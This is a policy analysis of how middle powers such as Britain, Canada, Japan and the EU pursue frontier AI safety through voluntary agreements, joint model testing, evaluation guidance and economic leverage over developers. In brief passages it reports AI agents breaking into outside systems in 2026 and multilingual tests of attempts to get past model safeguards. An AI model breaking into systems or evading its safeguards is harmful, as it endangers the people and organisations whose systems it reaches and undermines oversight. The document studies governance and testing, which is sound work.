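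In South Korea, the alarm led opposition lawmakers to propose a bill that would let the government designate dangerous models, but in its own framework in November the government still preferred existing laws and support for industry. In France, the frontier duties were already law. The summer's hacking incidents led the European Commission to use its powers to demand information, and led Macron to seek voluntary commitments.

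In Singapore, the alarm changed the ministers' tone but led to no binding rules. Canada's chatbot bill was prompted by the Tumbler Ridge shooting rather than this alarm. No similar change is publicly known in the UAE.

In Britain, the alarm led ministers to seek new powers over AI, but it also gave them another reason to avoid a confrontation with foreign developers. They wanted American models for cyber defence, which made losing access to those models seem more dangerous. Japan responded to the same threat by drafting duties for foreign developers.

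## International safety agreements and shared testing led by middle powers

Middle powers have started or hosted most of the international agreements on frontier AI safety, but nearly all are voluntary. The agreements have given governments a common description of the risks and the beginnings of a common way to test models. None of them gives a government the power to make a developer submit to a test or to make it hold back a release.

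The table compares them on the same four questions. It leaves out the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, which binds the states that ratify it but deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

| | Who joined | What it asks for | Who checks | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima AI Process, 2023 | G7 governments; companies that choose to report | Public reports on managing risks | No auditor | Readers can compare companies' accounts |
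| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first | Safety frameworks with limits on risk | The companies themselves | Some developers wrote their first framework |
| International AI Safety Report, from 2025 | About 100 experts; advisers from 30 countries | Nothing | Experts review the text | Shared vocabulary for the risks |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Researchers from universities, companies and institutes | Nothing; it suggests research | Nobody | Hard to trace |
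| Network of AI institutes, 2024 | Nine countries and the EU | Joint tests and guidance | Members compare methods | Common guidance since July 2026 |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six governments and ten companies at first | Outside testing "where appropriate", shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts | Nobody yet | Too early to tell |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | AI companies | Respect for ten principles | Nobody | Too early to tell |
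| Manchester Compact | Nobody yet | Four guardrails | Undecided | Only proposed |

### Company promises from Hiroshima and Seoul

Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, when it chaired the G7 group of rich democracies. The group agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Companies can report to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that works on economic policy. They answer questions about how they follow the code, including how they identify risks and protect their models.

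The OECD publishes developers' answers without auditing them. Readers can compare how two developers describe their testing, but can't tell whether either left out an unfavorable result. Japan's government apparently considers this kind of openness insufficient, since it is now drafting a legal duty to report serious harm.

Many of the companies that filed the first reports had also made the Seoul commitments, according to the law scholar Rachovitsa in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*. The Seoul commitments were more specific, because each company had to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit nine months later. This was mostly existing practice for the largest developers, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published such frameworks. The commitments probably made more difference to smaller companies, such as G42, that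 were writing their first framework.

Not every company kept its promise. METR's list of 12 published frameworks includes those of Magic and Nvidia, which joined after the summit, so at least six of the original 16 companies are missing. When British politicians accused Google of breaking its commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro, there was no agreed body to decide whether they were right.

### Shared science

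At the Bletchley summit, Britain proposed an international scientific report on AI safety, and the first full edition came out in January 2025. About 100 experts worked on it under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its advisory panel included representatives of the UN, the EU, the OECD and 30 countries, including the United States and China.

The experts divided the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as many services depending on the same few models. They did not tell governments what to do, which probably made it easier for rival governments to take part.

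In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published 14 months after the report, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) adopted the three categories to describe how an AI crisis might begin. But they also found that allies and rivals still disagreed over basic facts about AI. A common list of risks evidently hasn't produced agreement on how serious those risks are.

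The Singapore Consensus has a narrower purpose. Researchers from American, Chinese and other institutions met in Singapore in April 2025 and agreed on three areas of technical work: assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that people can trust, and keeping control of them once they are in use. The idea is that competitors can share some of this research because none of them gains from an accident at another company. The document commits nobody to paying for the research, and it is hard to show that any particular project exists because of the document.

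### The network of institutes and its new name

Government testers have worked together more closely. Their network, founded in November 2024, consists of Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Of the seven countries, only the UAE is not a member. China isn't a member either.

The network was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Rachovitsa writes that the United States and Britain proposed a different name in 2025, but the other members refused. The head of South Korea's institute said that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear".

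The members gave way at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology attributed the change to the pace of AI development and the network's long-term priorities. Britain also took over as coordinator.

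The new name may have helped keep the United States in the network. Measurement also interests businesses that only want to know which model works best, so the network's advice could reach more people. But its members now have less reason to discuss which test results should stop a release.

### Three joint tests

Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first tested a model together in November 2024, running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on two testing platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect. They wanted to see how differences in method affected the results and how to make the platforms work together, so the network's published findings were more about the testing process than the model.

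Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025. It tested whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts and gave them to two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get round the models' safeguards.

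How well the safeguards worked depended on the language and the type of harm. The testers also used another AI model to grade the answers, but its reliability varied too, so people had to check its judgments. Developers that test their safeguards only in English may therefore miss weaknesses that affect countries where few people speak it.

In the third exercise, published in July 2025, members tested AI agents on tasks involving leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, as the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) records. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Again, the members mainly wanted to improve their testing methods.

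The United States did not take part in the second or third exercise, so the middle powers carried them out with Kenya and the EU and without the country where most frontier models are developed. None of the three exercises decided whether a developer could release a model, so they don't show how the group would handle a real dispute.

### The evaluation guidance of July 2026

In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, promised that in July Britain would publish best practice on evaluating models, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The network kept to this date and completed its first guidance for a meeting in Seoul. The guidance is for third-party evaluators, who work for neither the developer nor the customer.

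Suppose such an evaluator wants to know whether a model could help an attacker find software flaws. Under NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the evaluator would:

1. define exactly which skill to measure, and why;
2. choose a set of tasks that is neither too easy nor too hard, and that the model is unlikely to have seen in training;
3. decide how to word the prompts, how many attempts to allow and how to score the answers;
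4. adjust the prompts and settings until the model performs as well as it can, if the aim is to find its limits;
5. run the test, record each change and look for errors.

If a computer program grades the answers, the evaluator should compare a sample of its grades with those of people.

The third step can change the result completely. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts is:

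1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

Two institutes could therefore report 20% and 89% for the same model and both be right. A government that didn't know about the difference might think one of them had tested a far more dangerous system.

The guidance covers only automated tests, mostly of what a model can do. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task. It doesn't cover tests of agents in depth and refers readers to other publications for details. This gap is serious because the worst incidents of summer 2026 involved AI agents that broke into outside systems.

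The members also left out how to interpret results, so an evaluator can follow every step and still have no agreed basis for telling a minister that a model is too dangerous to release.

The network's members plan to work on agents next, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Some are already answering questions that the network left open in February. Singapore's institute has written about testing a whole AI product and not only the model inside it. Canada's argues that evaluators should publish as much as possible but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or defeat safeguards. France's INESIA advises institutes with little money to start by identifying the decision a test is meant to inform.

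American influence remains strong in this work, and the middle powers are partly spreading and adapting American methods. The guidance builds on a document from the US standards agency, NIST, even though the United States had skipped two of the joint tests.

Britain is also making separate arrangements with other members. In October it renewed its partnership with Canada to share information on frontier risks and work together on technical standards. The two governments are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

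### The Paris Call

Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The first signatories were six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Four civil society groups also supported it, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

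The list stayed open, and a version published the next day in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but drops the Japanese company Sakana AI. Neither version includes South Korea, Singapore or the UAE.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration. Google is one of the three leading American developers, and no Chinese developer signed either. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

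The promises vary a good deal in strength. Developers "commit" to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks, and to having ways to shut down models they control, even during training and internal use. On paper, these commitments go further than the newer American state bills on frontier AI.

Developers will support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets AISI test some of its models could reasonably claim to comply. The signatories recognise the value of timely warnings about incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, but they do not commit to creating one.

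In one much stricter-sounding passage, the signatories promise to ensure compliance with "rigorous safety standards" under the oversight of national authorities, with independent evaluation. The effect of this promise depends on each country's law, and Canada and Britain have no such standards for frontier models.

The text contains no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French AI safety group CeSIA complained that it is too weak. The criticism is fair, but the governments also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a common format and to create a public repository. If they do, outsiders will at least be able to compare different institutes' findings.

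### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December, King Charles and several technology companies presented the ten Dumfries House Principles on AI at Buckingham Palace. They are named after the Scottish house where the King had met AI developers in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts private policy discussions, arranged the confidential talks that followed, according to its *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026).

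The principles set out by King Charles and large technology companies call for AI to serve people and the environment, for its benefits to be shared fairly, and for people to remain responsible for the most consequential decisions. They are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Google joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft in signing the UK's AI safety pledges. Google had stayed out of the Paris Call less than a month earlier. Its reasons aren't public, but a statement of values is easier to sign than a promise about outside testing and shutdowns. The longer list of developers is therefore weak evidence of their willingness to accept checks.

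### The proposed Manchester Compact

Britain wants the G20 to agree on a Manchester Compact when Britain holds the presidency in 2027. Unlike the signatories of the Paris Call, the G20 includes both the United States and China. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the support of both. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could block the compact or insist on vaguer wording.

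Burnham's four guardrails overlap with promises that companies and governments have already made. A compact would add something only if it settled questions that the earlier texts avoid:

| Guardrail | Closest existing agreement | What is still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| People can tell when AI goes wrong and step in | Shutdown promise in the Paris Call | Who can order a shutdown |
| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | Hiroshima reports and the Paris Call | Which incidents count, and how soon to report them |
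| Independent experts can check developers' work | The network's guidance | Whether developers must give them access |
| AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Seoul commitments | What to do about models anyone can download |

The Prime Minister's Office says AISI will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. Narayan said in October that the government would release an initial list of areas where it wanted progress. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. The offer could help governments that can't afford a large institute, though it doesn't give them access to unreleased models.

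Britain is putting an international agreement on AI regulation ahead of its own legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the talks fail, Britain will have neither the agreement nor its own AI legislation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is collecting evidence on Britain's role in securing a global convention on AI safety in 2027. A convention could bind the countries that join it, but no government has published a draft.

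The compact, the standards, the convention, the shared repository from Paris and the network's guidance on agents are all still plans.

### Can shared methods become norms before law?

Supporters of voluntary agreements expect good practices to spread first and become law later. A parliament that wants to require independent testing has to define a proper test, and it would save time by borrowing a definition that experts from several countries already accept.

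Safety frameworks are the best example so far of an international pledge later taken up under an AI law. Companies promised in Seoul to write them, and 14 months later the code of practice under the EU's AI Act included writing one among its measures for developers of the most capable models.

The evidence for testing methods is weaker. The EU's code also requires tests to be reproducible and to measure what they are meant to measure, and the network's guidance mentions this requirement. But the code came out a year before the guidance, so in this case the regulators set the standard first.

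Wilkinson and colleagues give another reason to build up expertise early. They argue that countries have usually agreed on strong international rules only after a disaster. The 2008 financial crisis, for example, led to stricter international rules for banks. Such responses worked best when governments could use existing institutions, experts and monitoring systems. On this view, the joint tests are worthwhile even if nobody acts on the results yet. The argument is sensible, but it can justify almost any meeting of experts, so it doesn't show which agreements deserve the effort.

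The same researchers make the main objection to voluntary texts, which is that recent efforts, including non-binding codes, "risk documenting this reality, instead of shaping it". The reality they mean is that governments want growth and rivals don't trust each other enough to accept limits. The Paris Call's reference to existing practices is an example of documenting rather than shaping, as are the frameworks that the largest developers had written before Seoul.

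An agreement has had an effect if a company did something it would not otherwise have done. G42 probably would not have produced its framework without one, and the same may be true of some of the Hiroshima reports. But no frontier developer has publicly said that it held back a model because of one of these agreements.

The objection applies less to the joint tests, because governments have gained skills from them that don't depend on what companies sign. An institute that has learned to check a model's safeguards in Kiswahili or Malay can use the same method on the next model if it can get access.

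## What leverage middle powers have over frontier developers

Middle powers control things that frontier developers need, including access to customers, memory chips, chip-making machines and sites for data centres. The EU's market and the chip supply chain give the most leverage, but using either could provoke the US government. A group of middle powers could probably win modest concessions, such as independent tests or incident reports, but is unlikely to make the United States or China stop building more powerful AI.

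| Lever | Who holds it | Cost of using it | Likely retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to markets | Mainly the EU, then Japan and Britain | Late or missing models | Tariffs; developers leave |
| Chip-making inputs and memory | South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany | Lost exports | Limits on AI chips and cloud services |
| Sites and energy for data centres | UAE, Canada, France | Lost investment | Developers build elsewhere |
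| Testing expertise | Mainly Britain | Staff and computing | Loss of early access |
| Public procurement | EU, Japan, South Korea | Dearer or weaker tools | Trade disputes |
| Joint diplomacy | Any group of countries | Small | Superpowers stay away or block a deal |

### Access to markets

A government can make safety duties a condition of selling AI in its country. If the market is large, a developer may change its product everywhere because a separate version would cost more. Lawyers call this the Brussels effect, after the EU's influence on foreign companies. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that access to the European market has already changed how large American technology companies behave.

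Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that this leverage is weakening. He thinks such laws work best the first time, when mid-level officials can settle the details before politicians take much notice. He sees the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, as a possible success of this kind. But heads of government are now paying attention to AI, and he expects developers to turn to the US administration for help if a European requirement becomes a real burden.

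Nobody has tested that prediction yet. The Digital Omnibus left the EU's frontier duties in place, but the European Commission has not fined a developer or restricted a model under them. An order that cost an American company a lot of money would show whether Leicht is right.

### What a developer loses by leaving

If the imaginary American developer with annual revenue of $40 billion sells everywhere except China, and its sales are proportional to GDP, we can estimate what it would lose by leaving each market. The GDP figures below are rounded from the International Monetary Fund's October 2025 estimates, which put the world economy outside China at about $98 trillion.

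| Market the developer leaves | GDP | Share of GDP outside China | Revenue lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | $0.6 trillion | 0.6% | $0.2 billion |
| South Korea | $1.9 trillion | 1.9% | $0.8 billion |
| Japan | $4.3 trillion | 4.4% | $1.8 billion |
| All seven countries | $16.9 trillion | 17% | $6.9 billion |
| Rest of the EU | $17.8 trillion | 18% | $7.3 billion |
| All seven and the rest of the EU | $34.7 trillion | 35% | $14.2 billion |

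The last row comes from:

$40 billion × 34.7 ÷ 98 ≈ $14.2 billion

A frontier developer could leave Singapore or South Korea without much damage to its business. Losing more than a third of its revenue would be far worse, since it would still have to pay for its data centres. To avoid that loss, it would probably accept an independent test, unless the US government told it not to.

Most of this market power comes from the EU. The EU, including France, accounts for about $8.6 billion of the developer's revenue, more than the seven countries combined, so a coalition of only those seven would have less market power than the EU already has.

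The developers' real losses could well be smaller. American developers probably earn more at home than GDP figures would indicate, and a company short of computing power could sell the freed capacity to customers elsewhere. The coalition's hospitals and businesses would have to do without the model.

That gives each member a reason to defect. If Singapore dropped its demand and the developer came back, Singaporean banks would regain the best tools and the developer's total loss would shrink by less than 2%. Singapore would still benefit from any safety improvement the others won. But Canada and South Korea could reason the same way, and the coalition would collapse if several members defected.

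Washington could speed this up by offering one country lower tariffs or early access to new models. The UAE would be especially easy to win over because it needs American chips. France, by contrast, can't drop out of the AI Act by itself, which makes the EU the most stable part of any such coalition.

### Chip-making inputs and memory

No country makes advanced AI chips alone. According to Brookings, American technology companies depend on Europe, Japan and South Korea for lithography systems (the machines that print circuits on silicon), optics, wafers, chemicals and the fast memory that AI chips use. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026, for Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy) says that machines from the Dutch company ASML could serve as a "weapon" to cut any country off from advanced chips.

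In theory, these countries could hold back supplies until American developers accepted safety duties, but the effect would be slow because chips already in data centres would keep working. An embargo might delay the next generation of models, but it would not stop a company from running a dangerous model it had already trained.

Using this leverage would also be very expensive. Korean memory makers would lose some of their best customers, and Leicht calls such a move "economically suicidal", though he thinks desperate governments might still try it. Brookings expects even a cautious middle-power project could lead Washington to restrict AI chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts or put pressure on allies through defence ties. American export rules also reach some equipment made abroad with American technology, so the United States has some control over the same machines.

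Japan's reliance on US chips shows how exposed middle powers are. Forty-four companies and organisations have invested in Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI for robots and factories, but the plan is to run it on about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

A supplier that uses its leverage even once may also lose it. Liu recalls that when Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea built up its own producers. The United States has far more money to do the same.

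For these reasons, Brookings advises against using supply chains to apply pressure and treats mutual dependence as a reason for restraint on both sides. That seems right for everyday policy. A country that holds a chokepoint may discourage Washington from cutting it off, even if it never uses the chokepoint. But a government that trades this leverage for guaranteed access to models will have less to bargain with over safety.

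### Sites and energy for data centres

Data centres need land, power and permits, and a host government could attach safety conditions to any of them. Canada has plenty of energy, and Meta has committed C$13 billion to a single data centre in Alberta, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*. That is more than six times the C$2 billion the Canadian government committed to computing.

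Even so, the Alberta site is worth less than 2% of the $700 billion or more that Meta and four other American companies expect to invest in 2026. If Canada demanded too much, Meta could build elsewhere.

A host country has more leverage once a data center is built, because the company can't move it. But cutting off the electricity to win a concession would deter future investors. The UAE is also constrained because its data centers are worth little without chips that need American approval.

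### Testing, purchasing and diplomacy

Expertise is a cheaper way to gain influence. Britain's AISI received access to Claude Mythos Preview when most governments had none, probably because Anthropic valued its skills. Its findings also influence politicians. Burnham cited an AISI letter when he called for a G20 agreement in November. The institute wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). But this influence depends on access that developers or the US government can withdraw.

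Governments could make more use of their purchasing as leverage. EU public authorities spend roughly €2 trillion a year on goods, services and building work, about 13.6% of EU GDP, according to Brookings. That is 200 times the public money behind the EU's current tender for large AI computing centres. Only a small part of this spending can go on AI, but tax offices and public hospitals could still refuse to buy models that no independent body had tested.

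Brookings wants governments to reserve a share of certain purchases for a common market with Japan and South Korea, mainly to help their industries. World trade rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, although they have security exceptions. A safety test that applied equally to every supplier should cause less trouble under these rules than a preference for local suppliers. It would also be easier to introduce than a new frontier law, and a developer that refused the test would lose only public contracts. For most middle powers, such a test is probably the best lever to try first.

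Joint diplomacy requires few resources but achieves little by itself. Chatham House suggests that countries negotiate as a bloc around two things AI companies want: customer trust and the stability of the systems they all use. It also proposes Switzerland, Singapore and Britain as hosts for emergency back channels.

Middle powers can annoy the American government just by discussing a coalition. According to Brookings, a draft State Department letter tells governments that membership of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese organisation, but the wording is broad enough to cover a coalition of middle powers too. Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent.

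### A coalition against superintelligence

Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, want middle powers to use several of these levers at once to prevent any country, including the United States and China, from developing superintelligence. They argue that a middle power can neither win the race to superintelligence nor stop it alone, and may end up making a "Vassal's Wager", allying itself with a superpower and hoping that the winner respects its independence.

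Under the proposal, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement, and imports of AI services from them. If a country went ahead with dangerous research, all members would impose stricter export controls, then sanctions, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could claim a right of self-defence. Acting together is meant to spread the burden of retaliation and make staying outside less attractive as the group grows.

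The agreement would take effect only when its members had at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. The seven countries and the rest of the EU have about 30% of world GDP but only about 750 million people, or 9% of world population. To reach 20%, they would need a partner as large as India, or several smaller ones.

Leicht praises the proposal's openness about how much force such a plan would need, but considers it an "impossible sell" because it has no easy way out once it starts and offers large rewards to a member that defects. He wants safety advocates to start from each country's national interest instead. They could help governments defend against misuse and prepare for a future in which AI moves work and income from their citizens to American companies. He thinks asking a government to use its limited leverage for the whole world's benefit damages the advocates' credibility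 at home.

Leicht is right about defection. Governments are tempted to defect even in the market example, where the demands are much milder, and few would risk economic war with the United States over a danger that many of their voters doubt. But he separates safety rules from national interest too sharply. Japan is drafting duties for frontier developers partly because it fears cyberattacks on its own systems, and a Japanese minister could defend those duties on national interest alone.

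### Pooling strengths or adopting faster

How much leverage a country needs depends on how AI develops. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, describe four possible futures, based on how fast the frontier moves and how far the best models lead cheap alternatives. In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap is large. The United States then has good reason to keep the best systems for itself, and a country that supplies something essential has the best chance of keeping access.

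They call the other three futures "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage". Because nobody knows which future will arrive, they recommend policies that work in several. They think a place in the supply chain is useful in almost every future.

Brookings proposes that countries pool their resources. Japan would contribute robotics and factory data, South Korea memory chips and AI models, and Europe money and customers. They would focus on AI for places such as hospitals, power grids and ports, where buyers may care more about who controls a system than about its price. Members would get access to shared computing and models only while they kept contributing, which would give them a reason to stay.

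Brookings puts the cost at several hundred billion dollars over several years, but the most plausible European funding would amount to only tens of billions. It cites Airbus as proof that European countries can build a successful company together, and warns against repeating Gaia-X, a European cloud project with little money and no clear owner.

A shared frontier model would cost even more, about $500 billion over four years by Leicht's estimate. Five American companies together expect to invest more than that in 2026 alone.

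Liu prefers small groups built around particular products. In one supply chain for light-based components in AI chips, French, Israeli, Swedish and American companies each specialise in a different part. Such a group spreads leverage without excluding the United States, but it would struggle to put pressure on American developers because the United States is part of it.

Others think middle powers should worry less about who builds the models. *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), by Leicht and Ball for the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that these countries can still lead in adapting frontier AI to their economies and public services. Leicht and Ball want contracts and institutions that guarantee access to imported models. The RUSI commentary *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* makes a similar case and calls for a partnership between Britain and Canada, with shared purchasing,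 standards and testing.

Adopting AI is a good way for a middle power to pursue growth, but its effect on leverage is mixed. A country that uses more AI is a more valuable customer, so developers have more to lose by leaving. But its hospitals and banks also come to depend on the developers' models, which makes a threat to exclude those developers less believable. Adoption is safer if public services can switch to another supplier without rebuilding their systems.

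### Carney's argument and Canada's claim to lead

Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, made the best-known case for joint action at Davos in January 2026. He said that middle powers had to be "at the table" or they would end up "on the menu". He described the change in the world order as "a rupture, not a transition", according to the University of Bath's *The UK and Canada*. He proposed that countries form a different coalition for each issue, with partners who agree on enough to act. This approach suits AI because a testing group and a chip group can have different members.

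Canada has some claim to lead because it has energy to offer and its universities produced much of the research behind modern AI. In June 2026, experts and officials met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss the International AI Safety Report. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that speakers wanted middle powers to create a new authority over AI companies, separate from the United States and China. One speaker said that employees of leading American developers privately wanted the same.

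Others want a broader agreement. In October, *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (Tapscott, 2026) supported a call by Canadian foreign-policy experts for a Middle Power Charter between Canada and the EU, and argued that the charter should cover technology and AI.

But Canada has little power to enforce anything by itself. One adviser in Ottawa said that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". Canada is also in a trade war with the United States, its main trading partner, so it has a strong reason to avoid another dispute. The same week, Carney reportedly agreed at the G7 summit in France that the United States could lead an AI coalition. And since Canada imposes no duties on frontier developers, it would be asking other countries to go further than it has. It would be more credible hosting a coalition than enforcing its rules.

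Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, is right that middle powers have to bargain with companies as well as states. Newman objects that Carney's plan overestimates governments, because private companies now hold much of the power, and points out that Nvidia's market value lies between the annual GDP of Germany and that of Japan. That comparison is misleading because it sets investors' valuation of a whole company against a country's output in one year. The June export order also showed that a government can still force a leading developer to switch off its best models.

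### Why Britain still needs the superpowers

Britain is the other obvious leader. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham has presented it as an honest broker for a global agreement. In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urged Britain to help other middle powers cooperate. By December, Krasodomski saw the G20 presidency as a chance to agree on guardrails against losing control of AI, but only if the United States and China joined.

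If middle powers restricted only American models, some of their companies would turn to Chinese ones, which are cheap and often free to download. Middle powers can draft the terms of an agreement and show that tests work, but they can't inspect a laboratory in California or Hangzhou without permission.

The G20 leaders will not meet under Britain's presidency until November 2027, and Burnham has admitted that the world can't wait that long to act.

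### When smaller states shaped global rules

The GDPR is the closest precedent for AI regulation. After it took effect in 2018, many companies extended some of its protections to customers outside the EU, and other governments wrote similar laws. But the EU is large, and companies could usually comply by changing how they handled data. A legal duty on frontier AI developers might require a company to delay or retrain its most valuable product, which the US government also regards as a strategic asset.

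Canada has led a coalition without the great powers before. In 1997 it hosted the signing of a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which more than 160 countries eventually joined, though the United States, Russia and China did not. The treaty could still save lives, because every army that gave up mines left fewer in the ground. Partial membership would work less well for AI, because a single developer outside an agreement could release a model that attackers use everywhere. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia, which shows that members may leave an agreement when their own security is at stake.

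Ireland's campaign against the spread of nuclear weapons supports Krasodomski's view. Ireland first raised the idea at the United Nations in 1958, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature ten years later, once the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a draft. Both powers had a motive to agree, because the treaty mainly stopped other countries from getting the bomb. A frontier AI agreement would have to limit the leading powers themselves. It would also be harder to check, because a thief or an employee can copy a model's weights onto a few storage drives, while inspectors can measure uranium.
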